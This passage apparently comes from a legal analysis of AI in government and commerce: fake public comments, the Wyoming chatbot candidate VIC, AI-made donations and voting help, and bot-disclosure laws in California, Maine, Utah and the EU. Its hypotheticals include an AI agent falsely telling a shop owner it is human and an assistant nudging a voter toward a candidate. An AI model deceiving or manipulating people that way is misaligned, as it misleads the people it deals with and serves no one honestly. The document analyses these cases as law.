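It addresses the problem of automated participation in government. The best-known example came in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. It received more than 22 million comments, and the New York attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign for the repeal, funded by broadband companies, produced about 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who had not agreed. One college student who opposed the repeal used software to submit 7.7 million under invented names.

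In 2025, a consultant used an AI-powered advocacy platform to send a Southern California air-quality agency more than 20,000 comments opposing a plan to phase out gas appliances. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) reports that the agency's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed authors, and at least three said they had not written the comments. The board dropped the plan. The bill's author, Christopher Cabaldon, told a hearing that AI-generated requests and comments were already overwhelming small local governments (KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (2026)).

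In both episodes, the senders pretended that the comments came from human beings. Nobody argued that software was entitled to comment on its own behalf, so an exclusion clause alone would have changed little. The Assembly committee likewise said of the original bill that, since no agency treated AI as a person, it was "not entirely clear what effect this bill will have." The committee therefore added two provisions that matter more than the definition.

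One of them forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to pretend that a human being attended a hearing, submitted information or otherwise dealt with a government agency. This would cover a consultant who knowingly used AI to send letters in the names of people who never agreed to them. It might not cover someone who copied the methods of 2017. The bill defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and a script that only combines stock sentences with names from a list arguably infers nothing. Tennessee's phrase "any type of machine" would have avoided that difficulty. The section does not set a penalty.

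The other provision protects people like Ana by allowing a natural person to use AI or autonomous agents "to facilitate the person's own engagement" with an agency, if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person." If Ana's city is in California, her single records request is well within that limit. She chose to make the request, and the agent only wrote and filed it. The city would have to treat her as the requester and tell her within the usual ten days whether it has records to disclose.

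The city's best counterargument is that Ana never read the final wording. In its findings, the legislature criticizes submissions that "lack genuine human deliberation or judgment," and a request she did not review shows less of both than one she did. But the operative text limits how much she sends and does not require her to review any of it. In effect, it sets an automation threshold based on quantity rather than human attention.

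Suppose Ana's agent decided to send the request to every city in California instead of just one. That would no longer be ordinary participation, and Ana would lose the clause's protection. The effect of losing it is unclear, because the clause provides only that the section "does not prohibit" her use of AI, and the section contains a definition but no prohibition. Each city would still have to decide whether the requester was Ana, who is a person, or her agent, which is not. The First Amendment Coalition, which opposed the bill, was worried about a similar case, in which a reporter or researcher uses AI to ask many agencies for the same records. It also argued that agencies can already ask people to narrow overly broad requests.

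Companies also face a difficulty because the clause protects "a natural person." A newspaper publisher that files requests with an agent cannot rely on it, although the publisher remains a "person" entitled to records. The records law adds to the problem by first including corporations in "person" and then excluding AI systems, robots "or other nonhuman entities." A corporation is plainly a nonhuman entity, but a court would almost certainly not apply the exclusion to corporations, because the findings refer to "legally recognized entities" as rightful participants. Even so, Nichols corrected the same mistake in Idaho, and the California legislature removed the phrase from the bill's other definitions but left it in this one.

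Cities may also be unable to tell who is behind a request. The bill lets them use verification tools that AI companies must offer under another California law, but the committee describes those tools as detecting AI-generated audio, images and video. They might expose a fake speaker on a video call, but records requests are text, as were the 20,000 comments. Oakland Privacy, the other registered opponent, pointed out that speakers at local meetings may use an alias and need not give an address, so officials trying to confirm that a commenter was human might have to demand information that the open-meetings law allows people to withhold.

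## Election law: an AI candidate in Wyoming

Wyoming has no exclusion clause, and its rules on who may run for office do not mention AI. Victor Miller, a Cheyenne resident, ran for office promising to let a chatbot make all his decisions if he won. Officials had to rule on the chatbot's candidacy twice, and both times they kept its name off the ballot. But they had no rule against the promise itself, and the law on eligibility would not have stopped Miller from keeping it if he had won.

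### The 2024 race for mayor

Miller filed to run for mayor of Cheyenne, the state capital, on May 31, 2024. Candidates had to write their name on the form exactly as they wanted it to appear on the ballot, and he wrote "Vic." VIC, short for Virtual Integrated Citizen, was a chatbot he had set up on ChatGPT. He planned to give it documents and let it decide what the city should do.

Chuck Gray, Wyoming's secretary of state and top election official, objected in a letter to the city clerk on June 10. According to Wolfson's *Chuck Gray Wants To Shut Down Wyoming's First AI Candidate* (2024), Gray accepted that Miller was a registered voter and a "qualified elector," the status Wyoming requires of candidates. He argued that VIC was not a qualified elector because it was not a real person, 18 years old or a US citizen. He added that writing "VIC" instead of a full name might also break the law.

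The city clerk, Kristina Jones, replied two days later that the candidate was Miller. He had filled in the papers in person, given his own contact details and met the legal requirements. According to Wolfson's *Cheyenne City Clerk Says Artificial Intelligence Candidate For Mayor Is OK* (2024), she wrote that he was "still the candidate" even if he had decided to take direction from an AI bot. She thought only county or state officials had the authority to interfere with his choice of name.

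Gray and Jones agreed that Miller could run and VIC could not, but they disagreed about which of the two had applied. The definition of a qualified elector does not help answer that question.

The county clerk, Debra Lee, decided on July 5 to list the candidate as Victor Miller. Wyoming lets candidates use the name by which they are "generally known," and Laramie County's *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* (2024) explains that Miller was not generally known as VIC. The county relied on his interviews, in which he had called himself a "meat avatar" and consistently distinguished himself from the program. Printing "VIC" would therefore have put an ineligible candidate's name on the ballot and confused voters.

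Brad Lund, a lawyer in the county attorney's office, gave a reason unrelated to AI. In Wolfson's *AI Candidate Can Run For Cheyenne Mayor, But Won't Be On Ballot* (2024), he compared Miller to a candidate well known as "Buck." Not every voter who saw only that name could be sure which Buck it meant.

Miller called the decision "lukewarm" and said he would make VIC stand for "VICTOR MILLER." In the August primary he won 327 votes (3.0 percent) and came fourth of six candidates, according to Ballotpedia's *Victor Miller*. The incumbent, Patrick Collins, won the primary with 57 percent and kept his office in November.

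### What "qualified elector" requires

An elector is a voter, and Wyoming also uses the term for people who may hold office. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum In Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), from an unrelated Wyoming case about independent candidates, traces both uses to the state constitution. Under Wyo. Stat. § 22-1-102, "qualified elector" includes every US citizen who is a genuine resident of Wyoming, has registered to vote, and will be at least 18 on election day.

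Citizenship is the hardest of these conditions for a machine to meet. The Fourteenth Amendment gives citizenship to persons "born or naturalized in the United States," and no program has been either. Companies count as citizens for a few purposes, such as deciding which court can hear a lawsuit, but they cannot vote.

The other conditions are weaker barriers on their own. A program running on a server in Cheyenne is in some sense located in Wyoming, and software written in 2000 was more than 18 years old when Miller ran for mayor. Registration adds a practical obstacle, since applicants have to prove their identity and swear an oath. Together the conditions describe someone who was born, grew up and lives somewhere, so they exclude machines even though nobody drafted them to do so.

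Like the Dictionary Act, the definition uses the open-ended verb "includes," but this is unlikely to help VIC. If people who did not meet the conditions could still be qualified electors, the conditions would exclude nobody.

This definition is also harder to extend to an AI than most of the wording in the Thaler cases. To call DABUS an inventor, a court would have had to stretch only one word, "individual," whereas VIC would have to satisfy several separate conditions. Even if Wyoming granted AI legal personhood, VIC would still not be a US citizen. A clause excluding AI would therefore add almost nothing to this definition.

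### The 2026 Senate application

In May 2026 Miller announced that he and his nephew Landon would run as meat avatars for VIC. Landon Miller applied for the city council under his full name, and the City of Cheyenne's *2026 Candidate Filings* (2026) lists him among nine candidates in Ward I. Victor Miller applied to run in the Republican primary for the US Senate and gave his name only as "Victor."

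Gray's office rejected the application because it did not comply with the ballot-name rules. According to the Wyoming Secretary of State's *Secretary Gray Denies AI on the Ballot* (2026), the office asked Miller to submit a corrected application and to clarify that he was a qualified elector "rather than an AI bot." Miller never submitted a compliant application and instead sued Gray in federal court.

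Reports differ on when Miller sued. *Wyoming Republican U.S. Senate Candidate Files Federal Lawsuit* (Winger, 2026) gives the date as May 28. *Cheyenne Artificial Intelligence Candidate Sues For Spot On The Ballot* (McFarland, 2026) says he filed on the Monday before the article, which was June 1. The lawsuit must have begun before June, because the court ruled on Miller's first request on May 29. McFarland was probably describing an amended complaint, since *Secretary of state rejects AI from registering for U.S. Senate* (Wyoming Public Media, 2026) reports that Miller amended his complaint after that ruling.

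Miller had asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that a court can issue before fully hearing a case. KOWB's *Artificial Intelligence Run For Wyoming U.S. Senate Seat Rejected* reports that Judge Alan B. Johnson refused. Gray's office said the judge found that Miller was unlikely to win and had not suffered irreparable harm. The judge only declined to intervene early, so Wyoming Public Media overstates the decision when it says the court affirmed the rejection.

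The dispute was also narrower than the publicity suggested. The office had rejected the application over a missing surname, and nobody asked the court to decide whether a program can be a senator. Even so, Gray announced that a candidate "must be a human being, NOT an AI bot," and Miller said that AI was on the ballot whether Gray liked it or not.

Miller's complaint makes eleven claims, including that Gray is violating his right to free speech by forcing him to use a surname. He argues that he is generally known as Victor and that journalists call him Victor Miller only because their style rules require a full name. He also points out that no other Senate candidate was called Victor. But the rule depends on how people generally know him, and voters can be unsure who a candidate is from a first name alone, even if no one else on the ballot shares it.

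Miller's complaint about unequal treatment is more persuasive. As far as he knew, no other candidate in the 2026 primaries had to confirm in writing that he was a person. Gray could hardly have doubted that Miller was one, since he had acknowledged in 2024 that Miller was a qualified elector. In Gray's favor, Miller had already threatened to give the chatbot his own name, so "Victor" alone could have referred to either of them. A surname would not have removed the ambiguity completely, but it would have matched the name on the ballot to a registered voter.

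"Qualified elector" may also be the wrong test for this office. The US Constitution requires a senator to be at least 30, to have been a citizen for nine years and to live in the state when elected. The Supreme Court held in *U.S. Term Limits v. Thornton* (1995) that states cannot add to the qualifications for Congress. In *Campbell v. Davidson* (2000), the federal appeals court that covers Wyoming struck down a Colorado rule that candidates for the House had to be registered voters. Gray may therefore have had no power to require a Senate candidate to be a registered voter. VIC would still be ineligible, because it also fails the federal citizenship requirement.

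The lawsuit did not get Miller onto the ballot. Wyoming Public Media described it as pending on June 8, and Winger reported no final ruling on July 1. Albany County's official results for the August 18 primary (2026) list five Republican candidates for the Senate, and Miller is not one of them. A later court victory could help him only in a future election.

### Following a machine's instructions in office

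Miller describes himself as a "rationally bound delegate," which he defines as a public servant who commits to leaving all decisions to AI. In Wyoming Public Media's *Candidate behind 'AI for mayor' loses the primary* (2024), he said he wanted VIC to operate as mayor while he acted as its physical hand.

The definition of a qualified elector does not prevent a candidate from letting an AI make his decisions, because it covers who the candidate is and not how he decides. Lund said the county's "only major concern was that the government is run by human beings," but printing Miller's name on the ballot did not guarantee that. If Miller had become mayor and signed everything VIC recommended, each signature would still have been his. That arrangement would resemble the AI-run LLC, in which a human owner is in charge on paper but never overrules the program.

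Existing law might limit how much power a mayor could give an AI program. American courts generally do not let officials delegate their discretionary powers unless the legislature allows it. That rule could stop a mayor from giving a program direct access to the city's systems and letting it appoint people without him. It would be much harder to use against a mayor who reads the program's recommendation and signs the appointment himself.

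A legislature could also try to ban the second arrangement, but officeholders already follow advice from staff, party leaders and pollsters. A ban would have to specify how much reliance on AI is too much, and someone would have to prove that a mayor had exceeded that limit. This would have been easy to prove in Miller's case because he announced his plan, but difficult with a mayor who did the same thing quietly.

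The voters who wanted VIC would have had little protection either. Courts do not normally enforce campaign promises, so Miller could have ignored the chatbot from his first day in office. Its maker could also have withdrawn it. OpenAI shut down the original VIC during the 2024 campaign for violating its policy against election campaigning, and Miller had to build a replacement on what he called a "burner account." Lund saw this as a serious problem for any government run by AI. Eligibility rules do not address it, since they cover the candidate's citizenship and residence but not who controls the software he has promised to obey.

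Steve Endacott, a British businessman, tried a milder version in the UK general election of July 2024. He stood as an independent in Brighton Pavilion and campaigned through an AI avatar called AI Steve, which talked to voters and gathered their policy ideas. Volunteers were to score the proposals, and Endacott promised to follow the results in Parliament. He received 179 votes, about 0.3 percent.

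Miller said that a similar campaign in the United Kingdom, presumably Endacott's, was "merely using it as a tool." The plans differed politically, since people would have made the final choices under Endacott's and VIC would have made them under Miller's. Eligibility law treats the two men alike. A candidate for the House of Commons must be at least 18 and a British, Irish or qualifying Commonwealth citizen, so Endacott, not AI Steve, would have held the seat. Because both men lost, no court has had to decide how far an elected official can go in obeying a program.

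### Whose donation is it?

Election law uses broader terms to regulate campaign money than to define candidates. The Federal Election Campaign Act defines "person" to include individuals, partnerships, committees, corporations, labor organizations and any other "group of persons," but it does not list software. The definition is this broad because the Act restricts what companies and unions can give.

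Suppose the $50 that Ana's agent donated went to a candidate for Congress. Under 52 U.S.C. § 30122, no person may make a contribution "in the name of another person." The agent entered Ana's name on the form, so one could ask whether it made a contribution in another person's name.

The agent was almost certainly not the contributor, because it is not a person under the Act and, more importantly, the money was Ana's. In *United States v. O'Donnell* (2010), a lawyer was accused of reimbursing people who had donated to a presidential campaign. A federal appeals court held that the ban on contributions in another person's name covers such schemes, because the true contributor is the source of the gift, not the intermediary who passes it on. Ana chose the candidate, approved the amount and paid, so she is the contributor.

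The agent also ticked a box, which Ana did not see, confirming that the money was the donor's own. Since this was true, it makes no legal difference whether Ana or the agent confirmed it. But suppose the card saved in her browser belonged to her employer, a corporation, and neither she nor the agent noticed. Corporations may not contribute to federal candidates, so the campaign would have received illegal money under Ana's name, along with a false assurance that no human had knowingly given. The Federal Election Commission can seek civil penalties for a violation without proving that it was deliberate. Criminal penalties require a knowing and willful violation, which would be hard to prove against Ana.

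The rule works well against someone who deliberately uses an agent to break it. In the 2026 elections, an individual could give a federal candidate no more than $3,500 per election. If a donor told an agent to split $50,000 among dozens of borrowed names, he would be the source of every contribution, even though software had typed the names. Congress did not need to define AI to reach this result, because the law attributes a contribution to whoever supplied the money.

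A campaign committee has to record a donor's name and address only when a contribution exceeds $50, so the Act does not require it to identify Ana. For a larger contribution, the committee would have her name, but the required record would not show whether she or a program had completed the form.

### "A person of the voter's choice"

Congress added Section 208 to the Voting Rights Act in 1982. It allows voters who need help voting because of blindness, disability or an inability to read or write to get it from "a person of the voter's choice," except their employer, their union's officers, or agents of the employer or union. A blind voter might prefer an AI assistant on her phone that reads the ballot aloud and answers questions about it.

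No court appears to have decided whether an AI assistant can be the "person" a voter chooses to help her under the Voting Rights Act. The Act does not define the word, so the Dictionary Act's default meaning applies, and software fits it poorly. The closest case law concerns which humans a voter may choose. In *OCA-Greater Houston v. Texas* (2017), poll workers refused to let a woman's son interpret for her because he was registered to vote in a neighboring county. A federal appeals court ruled that Texas could not restrict her choice in this way. The decision gives voters a wide choice of helpers but does not suggest that a helper can be a machine.

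A voter could try to get around this by choosing the company that runs the assistant. Companies are normally "persons," and Congress may have assumed so here, since it saw a need to exclude employers, many of which are companies. The argument probably fails, because some states require the helper to sign a form or swear an oath at the polling place, and a company could do that only by sending a human.

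Reading "person" to exclude software could also weaken the bar on help from a voter's employer or the employer's agents, which Congress imposed because they might pressure the voter. An employer that supplied the voter's AI assistant could argue that the bar does not apply because a program is neither a person nor, in law, an agent. A court could avoid that result by treating the employer as the one giving the help.

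The voter has a better argument if she describes the assistant as equipment. The Help America Vote Act requires polling places in federal elections to have voting systems that people with disabilities can use, and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires state and local governments to make reasonable changes for them. In *National Federation of the Blind v. Lamone* (2016), a federal appeals court relied on the ADA to uphold an order that Maryland let disabled voters mark absentee ballots with an online tool. Under these laws, she would have to show that allowing the assistant is reasonable, but not that it is a person. Officials could object that it might misread the ballot or send her choices to a company's servers.

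They could also point to rules about phones, such as Texas's general ban on using wireless devices within 100 feet of a voting station. But a voter who fills in a mail ballot at home can ask an AI assistant to read it to her without anyone knowing.

A voter who uses a program instead of a human helper gains privacy but loses a safeguard. Texas makes human helpers swear not to pressure the voter, an oath a program cannot take. If the program nudged her toward a candidate, the most relevant rules would probably be those on bots that try to influence votes, which only some states have.

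## Bot disclosure in the United States: California's law and its successors

California's Senate Bill 1001 covers bots meant to influence votes or sales. *Siri*, a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. The governor signed it in September 2018, and it took effect on July 1, 2019. The law punishes only people who hide that a bot is a program, so it would not stop an AI assistant from nudging a blind voter toward a candidate when she knows the assistant is a program.

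California legislators wrote SB 1001 with fake social media accounts in mind. The committee reports in CalMatters' *SB 1001* (2018) mention Russian accounts that spread propaganda around the 2016 presidential election, and Devumi, a company that sold followers to celebrities, athletes and politicians. Devumi controlled about 3.5 million automated accounts, and at least 55,000 of them used the names, photographs and other details of real Twitter users.

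### What the law forbids

California's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) defines a bot as an "automated online account" for which "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" are "not the result of a person." An account is therefore a bot only if a large enough share of its activity is automated. A program without an account, such as one that phones restaurants, is probably not a bot under this definition.

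California's law permits bots but prohibits using one with the intent to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity. The purpose must be to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the message in order to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable under this law, although other laws against fraud still apply.

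Concealing that a chatbot is a machine is therefore not enough to break the law. Suppose a shop's chatbot calls itself Emily and gives accurate answers about a vacuum cleaner. Customers may think Emily is human, but the shop has told them nothing false about the vacuum cleaner. If the shop programs Emily to say she has used it at home for three years, the shop probably breaks the law.

The same requirement may exclude Devumi's main product, purchased followers. They make a politician look popular, but following someone has almost no content for a voter to be wrong about.

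### From "natural person" to "person"

The bill began in February 2018 as a minor change to the rules on returning wine. In March its author, Senator Robert Hertzberg, replaced the text with a bill about bots. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018) describes that version, which defined a bot as software that imitates a natural person so well that "a reasonable natural person is unable to discern its artificial identity." This test depended on what a person could perceive, and it mentioned only human beings. The bill's separate definition of "person" included corporations and other legal entities from the start.

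In June an Assembly committee objected that "natural" made the bill too narrow, because a bot can imitate an organization as easily as a human. EFF, a civil liberties group, had given the example of @Ten_GOP, a Russian-controlled account that claimed to belong to Tennessee Republicans. The committee also pointed out that someone could use a bot to deceive a business, for instance by making false purchases. The California Legislature therefore removed "natural" from the definition of a bot and changed "natural persons" to "another person" in the ban.

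Both changes made sense at the time, because "person" referred to whom the bot imitated and whom it deceived. But in August the California Legislature rewrote the definition of a bot again, dropping the reference to imitation and covering accounts whose posts were not "the result of a person." The broad definition of "person" now applied to whoever was behind the posts. A company could therefore argue that its sales bot's messages are the result of a person, namely the company, and that the account is not a bot under the law.

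A court would probably reject this argument because accepting it would exempt nearly every commercial bot. According to the June committee report, the bill would also cover political bots "whether created by natural persons or legal entities." But the same report partly supports the argument by stating that bots "do not appear out of thin air" and that their creators speak through them. The legislature could have avoided the problem by writing "individual," as the statutes on electronic agents do when they refer to review "by an individual."

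### Counting Ana's messages

Even if "person" means a human being, the threshold is hard to apply to an account that a human and a machine share. EFF calls such a pair a "centaur." Suppose Ana and her agent send 100 messages from her marketplace account while looking for bicycles. Ana writes 20 herself, approves 30 that the agent drafted, and never sees the other 50. The machine's share of the messages depends on what counts as the result of a person.

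| Messages that count as Ana's | Number | Machine's share |
|---|---|---|
| Only those she wrote | 20 | 80% |
| Those she wrote or approved | 50 | 50% |
| All those the agent sent on her instructions | 100 | 0% |

The law does not specify which count to use or what percentage qualifies as "substantially all." Federal tax rules have set the same phrase at 80, 85 or 90 percent in different contexts. At 80 percent, Ana's account would be a bot on the first count, but at 85 percent it would not be one on any count.

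The result changes again if clicks count as actions. If the agent also opened 900 listings, the account performed 1,000 actions. Ana wrote 20 messages and approved another 30, so the agent's share is at least 95 percent unless everything it did counts as hers. The definition refers to "actions or posts" but does not specify which to count when they give different results, or over what period.

A more basic problem is that the threshold applies to the account, but deception happens in a particular conversation. A seller who receives one of the 50 unseen messages is in the same position no matter how many messages Ana typed to other sellers. A company could also exploit the threshold by having an employee write every fourth or fifth post by hand.

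Ana would probably not be liable even if her account were a bot. If the agent lied to a seller in a message she never saw, she did not intend to deceive him.

### The free-speech objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) opposed early versions of the bill. In a letter to a Senate committee, EFF (2018) argued that a bot's output is often human speech "processed through a computer program" and is therefore protected by the First Amendment. Because the March draft applied to misleading bots on any subject, EFF feared that it would discourage harmless ones, such as a bot that posts poetry or one that mocks people who will argue even with bots.

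The March draft also required large platforms to investigate complaints about suspected bots within 72 hours and decide whether to label or remove them. EFF expected trolls to report their opponents as bots, and platforms to act without checking. It also noted that the draft contradicted itself by defining bots as machines that a reasonable person could not detect, while requiring platforms to detect them in three days.

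In *Regulating Bot Speech*, Lamo and Calo (2019) worried that disclosure laws could threaten anonymity, because someone accused of running an illegal bot might have to reveal their identity to prove that they are human. Lamo and Calo also thought that these laws fit their stated goals poorly and could give private companies and foreign governments a framework for censorship.

An experiment by the political scientist Kevin Munger shows why a hidden bot can be valuable. He created Twitter bots that posed as black or white men and replied to users who had posted a racist slur, reminding them that such language hurts real people. The rebukes worked best when they seemed to come from white men with many followers. Munger could not have run this experiment with accounts that announced they were bots.

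The amendments answered most of these objections. In June the legislature removed the platforms' duties and limited the bill to sales and votes, so it does not cover Munger's experiment or the poetry bot. EFF says the August definition also excludes scheduled tweets and vacation replies, presumably because a human writes them. The legislature's records still listed EFF as an opponent at the end of August, but after the governor signed the bill, EFF called the changes "a crucial victory."

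EFF also praised the law for covering only platforms with at least 10 million monthly US visitors, but this seems to be a misreading. The law uses that threshold to define "online platform," a term it uses only to say that it imposes no duty on such platforms' service providers. The ban applies to anything "online," which includes any public-facing website or app.

The rule on votes remains the part of the law most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. In Stanford CIS's *How Bots Could Hack Your Health*, Calo says that messages meant to influence a vote can be difficult to distinguish from political speech, which courts protect more strongly than advertising. *I Smell a Bot*, a law review comment, suggests expanding the commercial part of the law so that the law no longer seems to target political content. However, the law requires only a true statement that a bot is a bot, not the owner's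 name, and it applies only to people who set out to deceive. These limits make the enacted version much easier to defend than the March draft, but no court appears to have ruled on whether it is constitutional.

### Little sign of enforcement

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* questions how much good labeling laws do, arguing that they will not teach people to check their sources or help platforms find malicious bots any faster. SB 1001's record gives little reason to disagree, since there seems to be no publicly reported case in which California's attorney general or a local prosecutor has enforced it. A July 2025 Senate committee report reviewing the law described several chatbots that had falsely claimed to be human but mentioned no case under SB 1001.

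SB 1001 sets no penalty and does not give victims a right to sue. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected prosecutors to use the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can sue under that law only if they have lost money or property. A customer who bought a worthless product because of a bot might qualify, but a voter who believed a bot's lie about a candidate would not.

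Violations are also hard to prove, because a prosecutor has to show how much of the account's activity was automated and what its user intended, and the user holds most of the evidence. General laws against deception are easier to use. In 2019 both New York's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission settled with Devumi or its owner without needing to define a bot.

### The attempt to replace the definition

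Assembly Member Lori Wilson introduced AB 410 in February 2025 to update the law for generative AI. The last version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) defined a bot as an account or application "that a reasonable person could believe is a human being" and whose actions or posts were substantially all the output of generative AI.

Anyone who used a bot to communicate "autonomously" would have had to make sure that it disclosed at first contact that it was a bot, answered truthfully if asked, and did not try to mislead anyone about being a bot. These duties would have applied to conversations on any subject, and prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation without proving an intent to deceive.

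The new definition would have closed the loophole for companies because it no longer depended on the word "person." The first draft had kept "not the result of a person" and added "or are the result of generative artificial intelligence." According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), the advocacy group Oakland Privacy objected that listing AI separately implied it might be a person. The final wording avoided this implication without an exclusion clause.

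But AB 410 would also have narrowed the old ban on deceptive bots by applying the new definition to it. A script that posts stock sentences does not use generative AI, so it would no longer have counted as a bot. The ban would not have covered simple automated accounts like many of those that prompted SB 1001.

Ana's position would have been clearer, though not completely clear. The agent generated 80 of her 100 messages, including the ones she approved. If 80 percent is "substantially all" and a reasonable person could take her account for a human, the account is a bot. She would then have to disclose the agent's role in the 50 messages she never saw, but probably not in the 30 she approved, since the committee wanted to exempt bots under human oversight. If 80 percent is too low, she would not have to disclose the agent's role in any of the messages.

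EFF again argued that a disclosure rule for all bots would violate the First Amendment. The committee replied by citing Justice Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which she suggested that constitutional protection may weaken when an AI system makes choices with little human involvement. This argument is reasonable for the chatbot's own words but less convincing for the disclosure, because the duty to disclose falls on the human or company using the bot, who has a right not to speak. The committee's better argument was that courts routinely uphold requirements to disclose facts.

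The bill had broad support, including from Microsoft. CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025) records that the bill passed the Assembly 77 to 2 and a Senate committee 13 to 0. On August 29, 2025, the Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews the cost of bills, held it back. Its staff had warned of unknown but potentially significant costs to the courts.

CalMatters lists no later action on AB 410, and AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025) still showed it as a proposal in April 2026. The bill appears to have died when California's two-year legislative session ended on November 30, 2026, because bills that have not passed by the end of a session die.

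### Laws based on what people perceive

California abandoned the perception test in 2018, but other laws have since adopted it. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person would mistakenly believe that the chatbot is human, its operator must give clear notice that it is not. Operators must always tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours. Unlike SB 1001, SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. It does not cover bots that businesses use only for customer service.

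Maine's chatbot law, LD 1727, has been in effect since September 2025. It applies when someone uses a chatbot or other computer technology in trade with a consumer. If a reasonable consumer might believe they are dealing with a human being, the consumer must receive clear notice that they are not. A violation counts as an unfair trade practice.

A 2024 Utah law, which the legislature narrowed in 2025, requires a supplier that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it if the customer clearly asks whether they are dealing with a human. Members of licensed professions must disclose this without being asked in certain high-risk conversations, such as those involving medical advice.

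These laws handle the case of Emily, the shop's chatbot, much better than SB 1001 does. In Maine the shop would have to disclose that Emily is a machine even if everything it said about the vacuum cleaner was true. The duty does not depend on how many messages Emily writes, so the shop cannot avoid it by having employees write some of its other posts. The law refers to a "human being," so the shop cannot argue that disclosure is unnecessary because the shop itself is a legal person. The law also avoids the contradiction EFF found in the March 2018 draft, because it places the duty on the business, which knows what it has deployed.

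It is still unclear whether a customer is dealing with a human being when a chatbot drafts every reply and an employee glances at each one before sending it. Utah's definition of generative AI partly answers this, because it covers only systems that work "with limited or no human oversight," but someone still has to decide how much oversight counts as limited.

The test also depends on what people expect. As customers get used to chatbots, a reasonable person may assume that any online assistant is a machine, and the duty to disclose will then shrink without any change in the statute. This does little harm to people who share that assumption, but people less familiar with the technology could lose the protection. Utah's rule requires disclosure when a person asks, whatever people generally expect, but it helps only those who think to ask.

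### When the customer uses the machine

Lamo and Calo open their article with Google Duplex, which Google introduced in 2018 to book restaurant tables and hair appointments by phone. It imitated human speech, including pauses and "ums," so a receptionist was unlikely to realize the caller was a machine. After criticism, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself.

None of the newer laws would have required that promise. Maine's law does not protect the receptionist, because she works for a business and is not a consumer. Utah's law puts the duty on the supplier, but here the customer is using the machine. SB 243 does not apply because Duplex is not a companion chatbot.

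The same gap would protect Ana if she sent her agent to bargain with a bicycle shop. The owner might spend an hour trying to persuade someone he thinks is a hesitant customer, then lower his price. If he asked whether he was talking to a real person and the agent said yes, the lie would not violate any of the three laws.

SB 1001 comes closer to covering this case. It protects "another person," which includes a company, and it applies to attempts to encourage a sale as well as a purchase. The committee that removed "natural" from the bill wanted to protect businesses from deceptive bots. But the shop owner would still have to show that the automation threshold was met and that Ana intended to deceive him.

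There are reasons to give businesses less protection. A large retailer can set conditions for using its website and may be able to detect automated customers, and a shop that gets a fair price has not lost much. Small shops are more vulnerable, especially if Ana's agent bargains with 50 of them at once and most of the owners spend time on a sale they were unlikely to make.

Maine could cover these owners by replacing "consumer" with "person" and extending its rule beyond people engaged in trade. Ana would then be responsible if her agent failed to make the disclosure, though she might not know it had failed. Requiring the agent's developer to build in the disclosure would be more practical, and the EU's version of the perception test does roughly this.

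## The EU AI Act's duty to tell people they are dealing with AI

The European Union's AI Act places the duty to disclose on the provider of an AI system, even when someone else uses it. Article 50(1), which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires providers to design systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, according to the text in ai-act-law.eu's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. Providers don't have to give notice if it is obvious that the system is AI. Another exception covers systems that the law authorizes for investigating crimes, such as an undercover AI agent, but not a police chatbot that the public uses to report offenses.

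A provider is a human, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. The Act also covers free systems, and systems from outside the EU if people use their output in the EU.

Article 50(1) uses "natural person" for the human being whom the rule protects. Applying it doesn't require deciding whether a machine can be an inventor or author, as in Thaler's cases, or whether posts are "the result of a person," as under California's bot law. The provider's duty would stay the same even if a legislature made software a legal person. The Act does have to define an AI system, which it describes as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs.

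Article 50(1) protects natural persons, which includes a company's employees but not the company itself. Maine's law did not protect the receptionist who took a call from Google Duplex, because she was not a consumer, but Article 50(1) would entitle her to know that the caller was a machine.

### Four conditions

On July 20, 2026, less than two weeks before the rule took effect, the European Commission explained it in *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. The document divides Article 50(1) into four conditions, and a system has to meet all of them.

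The duty applies only to AI systems, which excludes ordinary out-of-office emails and rule-based quick replies. A script that only posts stock sentences would probably fall outside it too, even if it fooled many people. The system must also be intended to interact with people, meaning that it can take part in a two-way exchange with a "genuine conversational or responsive character." A single question and answer is enough, and the system may start the exchange. Spam filters and cameras that unlock a door for a face they recognize do not qualify.

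The interaction must be direct. If a customer service employee uses an AI tool to help answer a customer, the customer is dealing with the employee. Finally, a natural person must be on the other side. The Commission excludes robots in closed factories and exchanges between AI systems whose output is not meant to reach a human.

Suppose Ana and everyone her agent contacts live in the EU. The bicycle seller reads and answers the agent's messages, so the duty clearly covers him. A city clerk will probably read the records request and may reply, so the agent should tell the clerk it is an AI too. The duty may not apply to the concert ticket purchase, because an automated checkout can process the order without any human seeing it.

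Article 50(2), which requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, might have covered the ticket purchase. Chan (2025), in *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, argued that this duty extends to an agent's web requests and clicks, since the Act's definition of an AI system counts decisions that affect "physical or virtual environments" as outputs. The European Commission's later question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, takes a narrower view and excludes outputs that pass only between machines without any human seeing them. Ana's agent can therefore probably buy the tickets without telling anyone that it is an AI.

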